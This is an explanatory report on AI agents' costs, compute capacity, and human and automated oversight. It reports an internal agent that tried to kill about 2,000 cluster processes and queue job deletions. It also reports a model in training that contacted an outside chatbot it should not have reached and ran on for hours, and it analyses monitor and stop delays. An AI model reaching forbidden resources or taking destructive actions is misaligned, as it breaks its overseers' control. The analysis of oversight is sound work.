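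The agent succeeded on about one contract in 1,400, with an average gain of $1,847. It needed one success in 1,500 to break even, so the search barely paid for itself. Gizmodo reports that the cost of tokens for such agents had fallen by 70% in half a year. Another fall of that size would cut the cost of the same search to about $1,040, raise the profit from $218 to about $2,650, and let the agent break even with one success in 5,000 contracts.

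The agents were also becoming more capable. Over the previous year, the simulated yield from exploiting flaws in contracts had doubled about every 1.3 months. However, two successes are too few to show how often a search will succeed, and the costs leave out labour and the risk of prosecution. Owners of contracts can also use these searches to look for flaws before anyone else does, and $1.22 is a small expense for an owner with thousands of dollars at stake.

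The break-even rule assumes that whoever chooses the task also pays for it, which is often untrue inside companies. Amazon shut down an internal ranking of employees by token use after some of them ran throwaway tasks to climb it, according to Axios' *Revenge of the AI bubble* (2026). These tasks had little value to Amazon but cost the employees nothing. Uber capped its employees' AI use after they spent the year's budget for Claude Code in four months. When firms set such limits, use can fall even as tokens get cheaper.

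Epoch AI found that recorded cyber incidents stayed flat after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a result listed in *The Epoch Brief* (Stewart, 2026). If the price and ability of agents were the main constraints on cyberattacks, attacks should have become more common. Attackers also have to move stolen money and avoid arrest, and cheaper tokens don't make either much easier. Providers' safeguards may have blocked some attacks, and defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws first. But Epoch's result covers at most four months, and incident records leave out attacks that nobody has noticed or reported.

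## Projections of price and of the number of agents

In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated how many agents the AI chips made from 2025 to 2027 could run at once. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, describe the method. It starts from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory mounted next to an AI chip's processor. Manufacturers can't get enough of it, so its supply limits how many chips they can make. The rest is arithmetic:

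chips = memory shipped ÷ memory per chip

agents at once = chips × agents per chip

full-time workers = agents at once × 168 hours ÷ 40 hours

The unit of hardware is one Nvidia GB300, or the equivalent in other hardware. A GB300 has 288 gigabytes of memory. An agent is one session that runs without a break, so it works 4.2 times as many hours a week as a full-time employee.

Stewart estimates that the chips could run 30 to 170 million agents on frontier models, with 30 to 60 million if all of them ran on Claude Fable 5. Agents across the full range would work as many hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. For comparison, the United States has about 100 million knowledge workers. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion people.

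Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* reports a serving benchmark of 57.5 agents at once on each GB300, which gives a rough idea of the middle step. If DeepSeek V4 Pro runs about as efficiently as the model in that benchmark, 1.9 billion agents would need 33 million chips, each of which could run only one to five frontier agents instead. The choice of model therefore changes the total number of agents by a factor of 11 to 63, probably far more than any error in the memory forecast would.

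### Speed, chips and demand

The number of agents a chip can run depends on how fast each one must write and how long its history is. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) calculated how much text Nvidia's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could have produced at the end of 2025 running Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters. The calculation required at least 35 tokens per second for each user, roughly the slowest speed people find acceptable. Dividing the total tokens per second by 35 gives the number of users the chips could have served at once.

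| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all chips | Users at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

Multiplying the input by 16 divides the number of users by 40. The last row is too pessimistic for agents, because the calculation includes processing all the input from scratch for every request. In the recorded coding sessions that *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) uses to test chips, over 95% of the input comes from the cache.

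A count of agents is hard to interpret without their speed, because faster agents also take up more of each chip. 01.me's *How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (2026) estimates only 6.8 million digital employees, assuming that each runs at 100 tokens per second and that chips are busy half the time. It then counts each one as 10 to 100 people when the work is writing code or documents. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) projects still faster agents, with about a million copies of a model thinking at 50 times human speed on 6% of one laboratory's computing power.

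Epoch's total also assumes that all the chips run agents. AI companies need many of them for training and research, and Epoch AI has found that much of the world's AI computing power is not used by the top laboratories. If a fifth of the chips ran agents, the frontier total would fall to between 6 and 34 million agents, equivalent to 28 to 140 million full-time employees. Slow construction of data centres could also delay the chips' use.

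Li and Bye check the estimate against revenue by assuming that a fifth of the computing power goes to paid use. They calculate that this much use would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year at current list prices. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. At today's prices, $1 trillion would pay for 4% to 8% of the computing power.

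But today's prices are unlikely to last, as Duane McMullen points out in a comment on the summary. The revenue range spans a factor of two, as does the range for Claude Fable 5, so it may refer to that model. If it does, each agent would bring in about $50 an hour. With 33 million chips, each chip would earn $45 to $92 an hour, 15 to 30 times the $3 rent assumed earlier. Competitors would have a strong incentive to undercut that price. A chip may also serve fewer Fable agents than Epoch thinks, in which case the agent count is too high.

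Epoch AI has published arguments for both a shortage and a glut of capacity to run agents. In May it estimated that the supply of tokens from a given model was growing 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. It based the demand figure on total token counts, which include text that agents reread and the output of very small models. Supply has since grown faster than estimated. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the capacity to run agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, though computing power rose only 2.6-fold. In October, Li and Bye left open whether there would be enough work for the agents. Both outcomes are possible because demand depends on price. There might be work for hundreds of millions of agents at $1 an hour, but for very few at $50.

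Li and Bye count the hours agents work, but don't claim that an hour of an agent's work is worth an hour of a person's. They note that agents can work much faster than people but that the quality varies. At GPT-6 Astra's speed and completion rate on OSWorld 2.0, an hour of work yields about one finished task and three that somebody must find and correct. The estimate also includes hours that agents spend stuck in a loop. When Epoch AI earlier estimated about 7 million digital workers at OpenAI, it similarly warned that people can do many tasks that AI can't do with any amount of computing.

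### Two years of falling prices

The average action in the 30-step example costs 2.1 cents. The table projects this price two years ahead at three rates, each with some support in the historical price studies.

| Yearly fall | After one year | After two years | Actions per dollar after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13-fold | 0.16 cents | 0.012 cents | 8,000 |
| 5-fold | 0.42 cents | 0.08 cents | 1,200 |
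| 40% | 1.26 cents | 0.76 cents | 130 |

The results differ by a factor of about 60. The 13-fold rate is Epoch AI's average for the lowest cost of reaching a given benchmark score. The fivefold rate is the low end of Gundlach and colleagues' range for the cost of running a benchmark at a given score. Zhu's index of all posted token prices, adjusted for capability, fell by 40% a year.

In Epoch's data, prices fall 75-fold a year for scores that models have just reached, but only 4.7-fold a year two years later. If the rate declines smoothly in between, it drops below Epoch's average of 13-fold after about 15 months. A task that only the newest models can do would then become about 350 times cheaper over its first two years, while a task that models could already do two years ago would become at most 22 times cheaper over the next two. Projections that use the 13-fold average would therefore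 underestimate the price drop for the newest abilities and greatly overestimate it for routine work.

Routine work also has a lower starting price. If GPT-5.6 Luna can do the 30-step task, a firm that switches to it can cut its cost per action from 2.1 cents to 0.11 cents today, a saving of 95%. The projection from 2.1 cents applies only to tasks that need a model as good as Claude Opus 5.5.

The 13-fold rate may be too fast even for those tasks, because Epoch measured it on exams and games, where some of the fall came from shorter reasoning. Shorter reasoning saves output tokens, which make up only a fifth of the bill in the 30-step task, and the agent still has to read the screen or the file however briefly it replies. Zhu's rate is probably too slow for a buyer who shops around, since it leaves out shorter answers and cheaper cached input. For planning the cost of a task that agents already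 do well, fivefold a year seems the most defensible of the three rates, though nobody has measured it reliably on agents' work.

Charges for anything other than tokens may not fall. If an action cost 0.012 cents, Anthropic's one-cent web search would cost as much as about 80 actions.

### What could slow the fall

Memory is the most immediate limit. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon took more than 90% of the supply of high-bandwidth memory, by value, in 2025. It also estimates that high-bandwidth memory rose from 52% of these companies' spending on chip components in early 2024 to 63% at the end of 2025. Agents add to the demand because servers have to keep their long histories in memory between steps. Downing (2026), in *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, while people used 1.4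 trillion. Fan (2026), in *AI efficiency fuels Jevons Paradox debate over HBM demand*, points out that cheaper tasks may not ease the shortage, because people may run more of them.

Higher memory prices raise the price of a token by less than memory's share of component costs suggests. Goldman Sachs puts chipmakers' gross margins above 70%, so components account for less than 30% of a chip's price. If memory doubled in price and chipmakers passed on only the extra cost, a chip would cost at most 19% more. A fivefold yearly fall in token prices would offset that increase in just over a month. The memory shortage matters more because it limits the number of chips, and a seller whose chips are all in use has little reason to cut prices. Goldman Sachs expects the shortage to last at least 12 months and thinks production could catch up in about two years, which is the whole period of the projection.

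Chips also need data centres and electricity. Running 1.9 billion agents would take 31 gigawatts at the rate Wccftech reports for the GB300, which is 61,400 agents per megawatt. *Data centers reach the ballot in ten governor races* (Linford, 2026) cites SemiAnalysis' finding that 13 states account for 70% of the capacity that companies plan to add in the United States in 2028. Ten of those states were about to elect governors, and nine candidates for governor wanted to pause new data centres.

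Sellers also need to earn back what they spend. In its May article, Epoch AI guessed that OpenAI kept about half the price of its tokens as gross margin, and that the developer of Kimi K2.6 sold it close to cost. Giving up a 50% margin would halve a company's price, but the company could do this only once. Anthropic made an operating loss in the third quarter of 2026, and Goldman Sachs says that investment takes up most of the large cloud companies' free cash flow. Sellers are therefore likely to face pressure to keep or raise their margins.

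Epoch AI predicted in May that a shortage would raise the price of large models and move most users to smaller ones. The evidence since then is mixed, because the price of OpenAI's top model doubled in September but had fallen by a fifth by December.

New hardware pushes prices down. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems run agents at up to 35 times lower cost per token than its GB300 systems. If providers passed the full saving on to customers, prices would fall by more than they would in two years of fivefold annual falls, which amount to a 25-fold fall. But Nvidia made the measurements itself, the figure applies to the most favourable conditions, and providers will keep using older chips alongside the new ones for years.

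Customers' own choices can also cancel out a fall in price. Du found almost no trend in the price of the most expensive models, so a firm that always buys the newest of them may pay about the same per token in two years. If its tasks also grow from 30 steps to 85, the average cost of an action in the example rises from 2.1 cents to 3.7 cents.

### Gartner's forecast for 2030

In March, the technology consultancy Gartner (2026) forecast a much slower decline. It expects that running a trillion-parameter model will cost providers over 90% less in 2030 than in 2025. A 90% fall over five years averages 37% a year, which would bring the 2.1-cent action to 0.84 cents in two years.

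Gartner forecasts a slow fall in cost mainly because it holds model size fixed. It counts better chips, better model designs and fuller use of hardware, but leaves out the saving when a small new model replaces a large old one. That saving is a large part of the fall Epoch AI measured, so both figures can be right. Gartner also forecasts the provider's cost, not the customer's price, and says providers won't pass on the whole reduction. It expects total spending on running models to rise anyway, partly because agents need 5 to 30 times as many tokens per task as a chatbot.

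Even for a model of fixed size, a 37% annual fall in cost looks low. SemiAnalysis' cost figure for one GLM model fell by 53% within weeks in the autumn of 2026, on the same chips. Gartner's figures also imply a slowdown. It says models in 2030 will be up to 100 times as cost-efficient as similar-sized models of 2022. If a tenfold gain comes after 2025, the first tenfold gain took three years and the second will take five. Gartner doesn't explain in its announcement why progress should slow, and only its clients can read the full analysis.

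### How much faster an action could become

Providers can use cheaper chips to make agents faster, though the gain isn't automatic. In the SemiAnalysis test described earlier, writing ten times as fast made each token about 30 times as expensive. If prices fell fivefold a year for two years, the cost would fall 25-fold. A provider could then offer nearly ten times today's speed at about today's price, provided the hardware can go that fast. Better software also increases speed, and Epoch AI estimates that the best forms of speculative decoding triple the writing speed for the same number of users. Models can also save time by writing less before each action or grouping several clicks into one step.

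None of this speeds up the software the agent operates. Claude Opus 5 took 86 seconds for an average OSWorld task and spent perhaps 30 of them waiting for the desktop. If everything else became ten times as fast, the task would still take 36 seconds, which is only 2.4 times as fast.

Slow websites reduce the gain further. If each of the task's 16 steps also included a five-second page load, the task would take 166 seconds now and 116 with the faster model, a saving of 30%. 01.me argues that clicks, menus and loading times will keep computer-use agents close to human speed. The fastest agents now work at roughly that speed, although better harnesses could shorten some of their waiting.

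More agents don't speed up a single task whose steps depend on one another. A hundred agents can fill in a hundred forms at once, but each agent still has to wait for the website to load its pages and send a login code. If the form then needs a manager's signature, the agent also has to wait for the manager to read it.

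## Human review of agents' work

Cheaper tokens don't make a person's time cheaper. If someone paid $60 an hour takes two minutes to check the result of the 30-step task, the check costs $2, while the tokens cost $0.62. Switching to GPT-5.6 Luna would make the tokens 19 times cheaper but reduce the total only from $2.62 to $2.03. Checking would then make up 98% of the cost, so even free tokens would save only another three cents.

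The person's time also limits how many agents the firm can use. By the first section's estimate, the model takes about three and a half minutes for the 30 steps, so an agent that runs without a break finishes about 17 tasks an hour. The person can check 30 tasks an hour, which is the work of fewer than two agents. If agents became ten times as fast, a single agent would finish about 170 tasks an hour, and the person could still check only 30.

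### Four forms of review

A firm can spend much more or much less than $2 on review, depending on what the reviewer checks. The table is based on assumed times of ten seconds for each approval and two minutes for each result.

| Form of review | Time per task | Cost per task | What it can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve all 30 actions | 5 minutes | $5.00 | stop any harmful action |
| Approve chosen kinds, here two actions | 20 seconds | $0.33 | stop harmful actions of those kinds |
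| Check the result | 2 minutes | $2.00 | find mistakes in the finished work |
| Check one result in ten | 12 seconds on average | $0.20 | measure how often the work is wrong |

Having a person approve every action can prevent damage, but a series of harmless-looking actions can still lead to the wrong result. The agent also has to wait for each decision, so the task takes eight and a half minutes instead of three and a half. With a model ten times as fast, it would still take more than five minutes with approvals.

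Requiring approval for only some kinds of action removes most of the waiting. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent may read and search files freely because this changes nothing. In auto mode, an automated check replaces the user's approvals. The agent may then also edit files inside the project folder without a check, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder need a check.

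This approach is weak because the same kind of action can be harmless in one case and disastrous in another. A shell command may list some files or delete them all. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), almost half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allowed any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost anything.

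Checking an agent's finished work doesn't slow the agent down, and it can reveal mistakes that no single action would show. But it comes too late to prevent damage the agent does while working, and a reviewer who reads a finished report may not learn that the agent deleted a file while writing it. When agents get faster, finished work piles up or people use it unchecked.

Sampling is the only one of the four whose cost need not grow with the number of tasks. If someone checks *n* randomly chosen results and finds no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Checking 300 results costs $600 and can show that the rate is below 1%, whether the firm runs ten thousand tasks or ten million. But sampling doesn't catch errors in the tasks nobody checked, and a new model or a new kind of work makes the old estimate unreliable.

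### How people supervise Claude Code

People tend to stop approving every action as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models. Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while those with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

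Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is stopped by the user. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still supervise the agent, by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. In 32% of cases the user supplied missing technical information or a correction. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. The interruption rate therefore doesn't measure how often users prevented harm. Users who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

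Watching an agent is practical when its turns are short, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. For agents built by other companies, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

Agents can also ask for attention when they need it. Claude Code stopped to ask a question more often than users interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users could then have much less watching to do, though Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may not be asking at the right moments. Anthropic's study covers only its own models, and Claude classified the interactions.

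### What people approve

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approved 97% of its requests to carry out an action, but rejected 39% of the plans it submitted before starting work. Most actions are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Users may also reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, rather than because the plan contains an error.

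An experiment gives better evidence of carelessness. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

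At ten seconds per approval, human review would cost $5 per task and miss most dangerous commands. The testers may have been less careful than real users, because they were not working on their own projects and had nothing at stake. Anthropic commissioned this study of its own product and used it to justify making auto mode the default for most subscribers from 14 August. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approvals don't make people safe, but notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got past auto mode. He would like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

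Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review in May and June. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users choose the mode themselves and may choose manual approval for riskier work.

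Some of Anthropic's customers save their attention for actions that are hard to undo. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action by hand when an agent works on live systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs three or four agents at once in auto mode but reviews any comments the agents write on other teams' code before sending them. Anthropic chose these customers to promote its product, so they may not be typical.

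Users also finish more work when they give up approvals. Claude Code works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default, according to Vorwerck. Among business customers that adopted auto mode, its users produced about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). A colleague normally reviews a pull request before the author merges it, so users who save time on approvals may create more work for reviewers.

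### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines what happened to reviewers at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests and the work of 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

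The company reached its goal in the tenth month. The average developer's pull requests rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, and they also became larger. The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
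| any human review | 89% | 68% |
| a human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| an automated review | 19% | 84% |

If these shares apply to the 3.1-fold rise in volume, the number of pull requests that no colleague reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

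Reviewing also took longer. After adjusting for size, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging than others by the same author in the same month. Among all merged pull requests that received a written comment, the slowest tenth took over 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, up from about 63 before the increase. The company kept up mainly by sending less work through careful review.

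Despite this, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones didn't rise. When people followed up on their own changes, the ratio of bug fixes to new features was also no higher for AI-written changes than for others. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures miss slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain. People also have to notice a fault before they undo a change, and they were examining less of the code. The old reviews may have caught few serious faults, or the automated reviews may have replaced them well. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

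The study provides stronger evidence about output than about review. Developers started using AI at different times, so the researchers could compare the change in each developer's output with the change in colleagues' output over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI, at the level of use in April 2026, raised a developer's output about 1.5-fold. For review, they have only trends at one company, which was changing its review process at the same time. Those trends are consistent with a shortage of reviewers, but the company loosened its reviews before the shortage could stop it from reaching its goal.

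The company's bills also show that tokens can still cost more than review. Monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, when it came to about $19 per pull request. That would pay a reviewer earning $60 an hour for 19 minutes, probably far longer than it takes to approve a pull request without comment.

Public software projects show a similar pattern among people who run many agents. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests (proposed code changes) without signs of AI use, the same share as before coding agents came into use. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when each contributor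 counted equally. Among people who ran many agents, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The gap therefore seems to come from a few very productive people, whose work others reviewed less often even before they had agents.

Automated review doesn't necessarily ease the load on human reviewers. Developers surveyed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) said it improved quality and speed, but those who used it reported no less difficulty keeping up than those who didn't. Teams with the most work may be the most likely to adopt it, which could hide a benefit. The software company StrongDM has gone further, and its instructions to agents include the rule "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

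### From written code to released software

If people can't keep up with agents, finished products should increase less than the work that goes into them. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tested this with GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, and compared how their output changed.

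With all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 2.8 times as many commits (recorded sets of changes). They made 2.5 times as many pull requests and worked on 1.5 times as many projects, but released only 1.3 times as much finished software.

The researchers explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines work from the stage before with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more of one input does little to make up for a lack of the other. In a simplified version with a single stage and equal weights, the model is

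output = (½ × *A*^−3 + ½ × *H*^−3)^(−1/3)

where *A* is the amount of AI-assisted work and *H* is human effort, both set to 1 at the start. If *A* rises to 2.8 and *H* stays the same, output rises by only 24%. Even an unlimited amount of AI work would raise it by no more than 26%. If human effort also doubled, output would be 2.3 times as high.

These figures are consistent with review as a bottleneck, but they don't separate its effect from other causes. Between a pull request and a release, people also test the software and decide what to publish, and they can put more changes into each release. The researchers derived the elasticity from the decline between stages, so it isn't separate evidence of what caused the decline. Demand may be another limit. New apps became more common in the largest app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of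 the four marketplaces the researchers studied.

A direct test would vary the amount of reviewing, for example by giving randomly chosen teams more reviewers. Neither He and colleagues nor Demirer, Musolff and Yang could do this.

### arXiv limits submissions

An institution that receives work from outside can't simply tell its contributors to produce less. arXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers before journals have reviewed them, and volunteer moderators check whether each paper is suitable. Boboris (2026) writes in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that monthly submissions roughly doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, from 9,869 to 20,569, and roughly doubled again to 40,363 by September 2026. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support requests for staff and moderators.

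arXiv had already tried to make authors do more of the checking. In July, CERN Courier (2026) reported that anyone who submitted a paper with clear signs of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist, risked a year's suspension. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

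Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose, to a record 42,152 in October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%. Over the previous two years, growth had averaged almost 3% a month. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell. The limit still allows many more papers, because it doesn't affect anyone who submits one or two a month. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that it applies to the person who submits a paper, so members of large groups can take turns submitting.

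Avasthi (2026) objects that the limit ties the amount of published science to moderators' time rather than to the amount of research people do. Rejected papers also count towards the limit. The objection matters most for productive researchers whose papers are sound, since the limit applies equally to good and bad work. But without a limit, moderators have to spend more hours or give each paper less attention. arXiv's totals don't show how many papers AI helped to write, and only some of those would involve agents.

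### When better agents need less checking

Review could take less time if better agents made fewer mistakes. At Anthropic, the average number of employee interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on employees' hardest tasks doubled. Employees may have intervened less because the agent needed less correction, or because they checked its work less closely.

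Whether a check is worth its cost depends on what a mistake would do. If a result is wrong with probability *e*, a check finds a share *q* of the errors, and finding one prevents damage *D*, then a check that costs *h* pays when

*e* × *q* × *D* > *h*

Suppose a $2 check finds every error. If an error costs $5 to fix later, the check saves money only when more than 40% of results are wrong, so a firm could reasonably stop checking even a mediocre agent's work. If an error does $5,000 of permanent damage, the check saves money whenever more than 0.04% of results are wrong, so it is still worth doing after an agent improves from 90% to 99% correct.

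Reversible actions are therefore the best place to reduce review. They also seem to be very common. Anthropic estimated in February that only 0.8% of agents' actions through its programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the 30-step task had the same share and only irreversible actions needed approval, a person would approve about one action in every four runs of the task, at an average cost of 4 cents per run. But a mistake can be reversed in practice only if someone notices it in time. The 0.8% figure also comes from Claude's judgement of single actions, half of which were in software engineering, where changes are unusually easy to undo.

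A firm also has to know the error rate on its own work. Under the rule for sampling, showing that the rate is below 0.04% takes about 7,500 checks without a single error, which costs $15,000. Measuring errors well enough to stop checking costs more where mistakes are more serious. Growth in use also reduces the saving. If the error rate falls tenfold but the firm runs 20 times as many tasks, it will have twice as many errors.

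Both calculations can mislead when errors are correlated. Unlike a hundred employees, a hundred copies of the same model may all make the same mistake. Reviewers can find a widespread fault by checking a few sampled tasks. But at ten times today's speed, those hundred agents would complete about 17,000 of the 30-step tasks in an hour, and could repeat the fault in all of them before anyone looked.

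Two checks can also tend to miss the same things, in which case the second adds little to the first. In Anthropic's experiment, auto mode allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused six of those 116, but would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's. Together, the two checks would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous commands, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone.

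## Automated monitoring of agents' actions

People can't check every action of a fast agent, so firms have other AI models do much of the checking. A monitor, which is an automated system that checks an agent's actions, can review them before the agent carries them out or read the record afterwards. As with human review, checking first makes the agent wait, while checking afterwards may come too late to prevent harm.

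### Checks before and after an action

A blocking check holds an action until the monitor clears it. Anthropic uses one in Claude Code's auto mode. If the monitor blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in one session, the agent stops and asks a person, or the run ends if no user is present.

If each check takes one second, checking all 30 actions of the example task adds 30 seconds to its three and a half minutes, a delay of 14%. If the agent became ten times as fast but the monitor didn't, the task would take the agent 21 seconds and the checks would still take 30. A blocking monitor therefore has to get faster along with the agent or check fewer actions. If it skipped harmless kinds of action, as auto mode does, and checked only six of the 30, the delay would be six seconds.

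Checking an action before it runs can be worth the wait when the action would do great damage at once. Anthropic describes an agent inside the company that tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran, while a check an hour later would have been too late to prevent the loss.

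GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes offline monitoring, in which monitors read transcripts of what agents have already done and flag suspicious activity for people to judge. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), OpenAI's system for its own coding agents worked this way in March, using GPT-5.4 Thinking to read each session after it ended.

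A monitor that reads a whole session can detect a harmful pattern in actions that look harmless one by one. It can also be cheaper to run, because its requests can wait for hours and so qualify for discounts on slow background processing. Agents can rarely use these discounts.

Some monitors follow a session as it runs, without holding up each action. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that OpenAI added after a model trained for long tasks misbehaved in ways that earlier tests had not covered. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume it after a false alarm. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity.

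### How many actions happen before the stop

A later check can limit harm if it leads to a stop before the agent has done much more. The number of actions in the meantime is

actions before the stop = agents × (time to detect + time to decide + time to stop) ÷ time per action

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring flags worrying activity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026). If the monitor finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

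In a real case that took longer, an agent in training sent a question on 20 September to an outside chatbot that it should not have been able to reach. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the monitoring system detected the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to look into it three minutes later, but the job ran for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

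In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* described a faster, central system for stopping jobs. It is connected to all the models running in the company's research and halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The table shows how many actions one agent could take in each of these periods.

| Period | 10 seconds per action | 1 second per action |
|---|---|---|
| Control Room's stop, 35 seconds | 3 | 35 |
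| September case, until a person looked, 18 minutes | 108 | 1,080 |
| August rules, alert and decision, one hour | 360 | 3,600 |
| September case, until the job stopped, at least 2.5 hours | 900 | 9,000 |

At one second per action, an agent finishes the 30-step task in 30 seconds. Even if someone ordered a stop at the first step, Control Room might act too late. A check after the task ends can still show what needs repair, but it can't prevent the agent's actions.

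Large groups of agents make the problem worse. OpenAI has had 10,000 agents work together on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics. If each agent takes ten seconds per action, a group of that size takes 35,000 actions in 35 seconds.

Control Room acts on the servers that run the models, so it works whether or not a researcher has built a stop function into a program. According to 日本時事新聞, the 35-second delay occurs because the servers store each permission to run and wait a while before checking it again. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops. This is the safer choice, but it means a fault in one system can halt a lot of research.

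The faster stop shortens only the last of the three times in the formula. How much it would have helped in September depends on how much of the two and a half hours people spent deciding. The system now also stops a research job without waiting for a person to decide if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Control Room covers OpenAI's research, so these times don't apply to customers' agents.

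### The monitor's share of the bill

Suppose a monitor reads 2,000 tokens and writes 20 for each action. At GPT-5.6 Luna's rates of $0.20 per million tokens read and $1.20 per million written, each check costs 0.042 cents. That is 2% of the price of a 2.1-cent action by Claude Opus 5.5, but 39% of the price of a 0.11-cent action by Luna. A firm that switches its agents from Opus to Luna and keeps the same monitor still cuts most of its spending, but checking becomes a large part of what remains.

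The monitor's share stays the same if the prices of the agent and the monitor fall at the same rate, and grows if the agent's price falls faster. This could easily happen, because prices have fallen fastest for abilities that only the newest models have, and a simple monitor doesn't need those. If the 2.1-cent action became 13 times cheaper each year and the monitor five times cheaper, the monitor's share would rise from 2% to 5% after one year and 14% after two.

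The share also grows if the monitor has to read more or be more capable. If Opus 5.5 monitored an Opus 5.5 agent, reading the full history and writing 20 tokens at every step, the monitor would cost 52 cents for the 30-step task, compared with 62 cents for the agent. Both figures assume that cached input costs a tenth of the normal rate.

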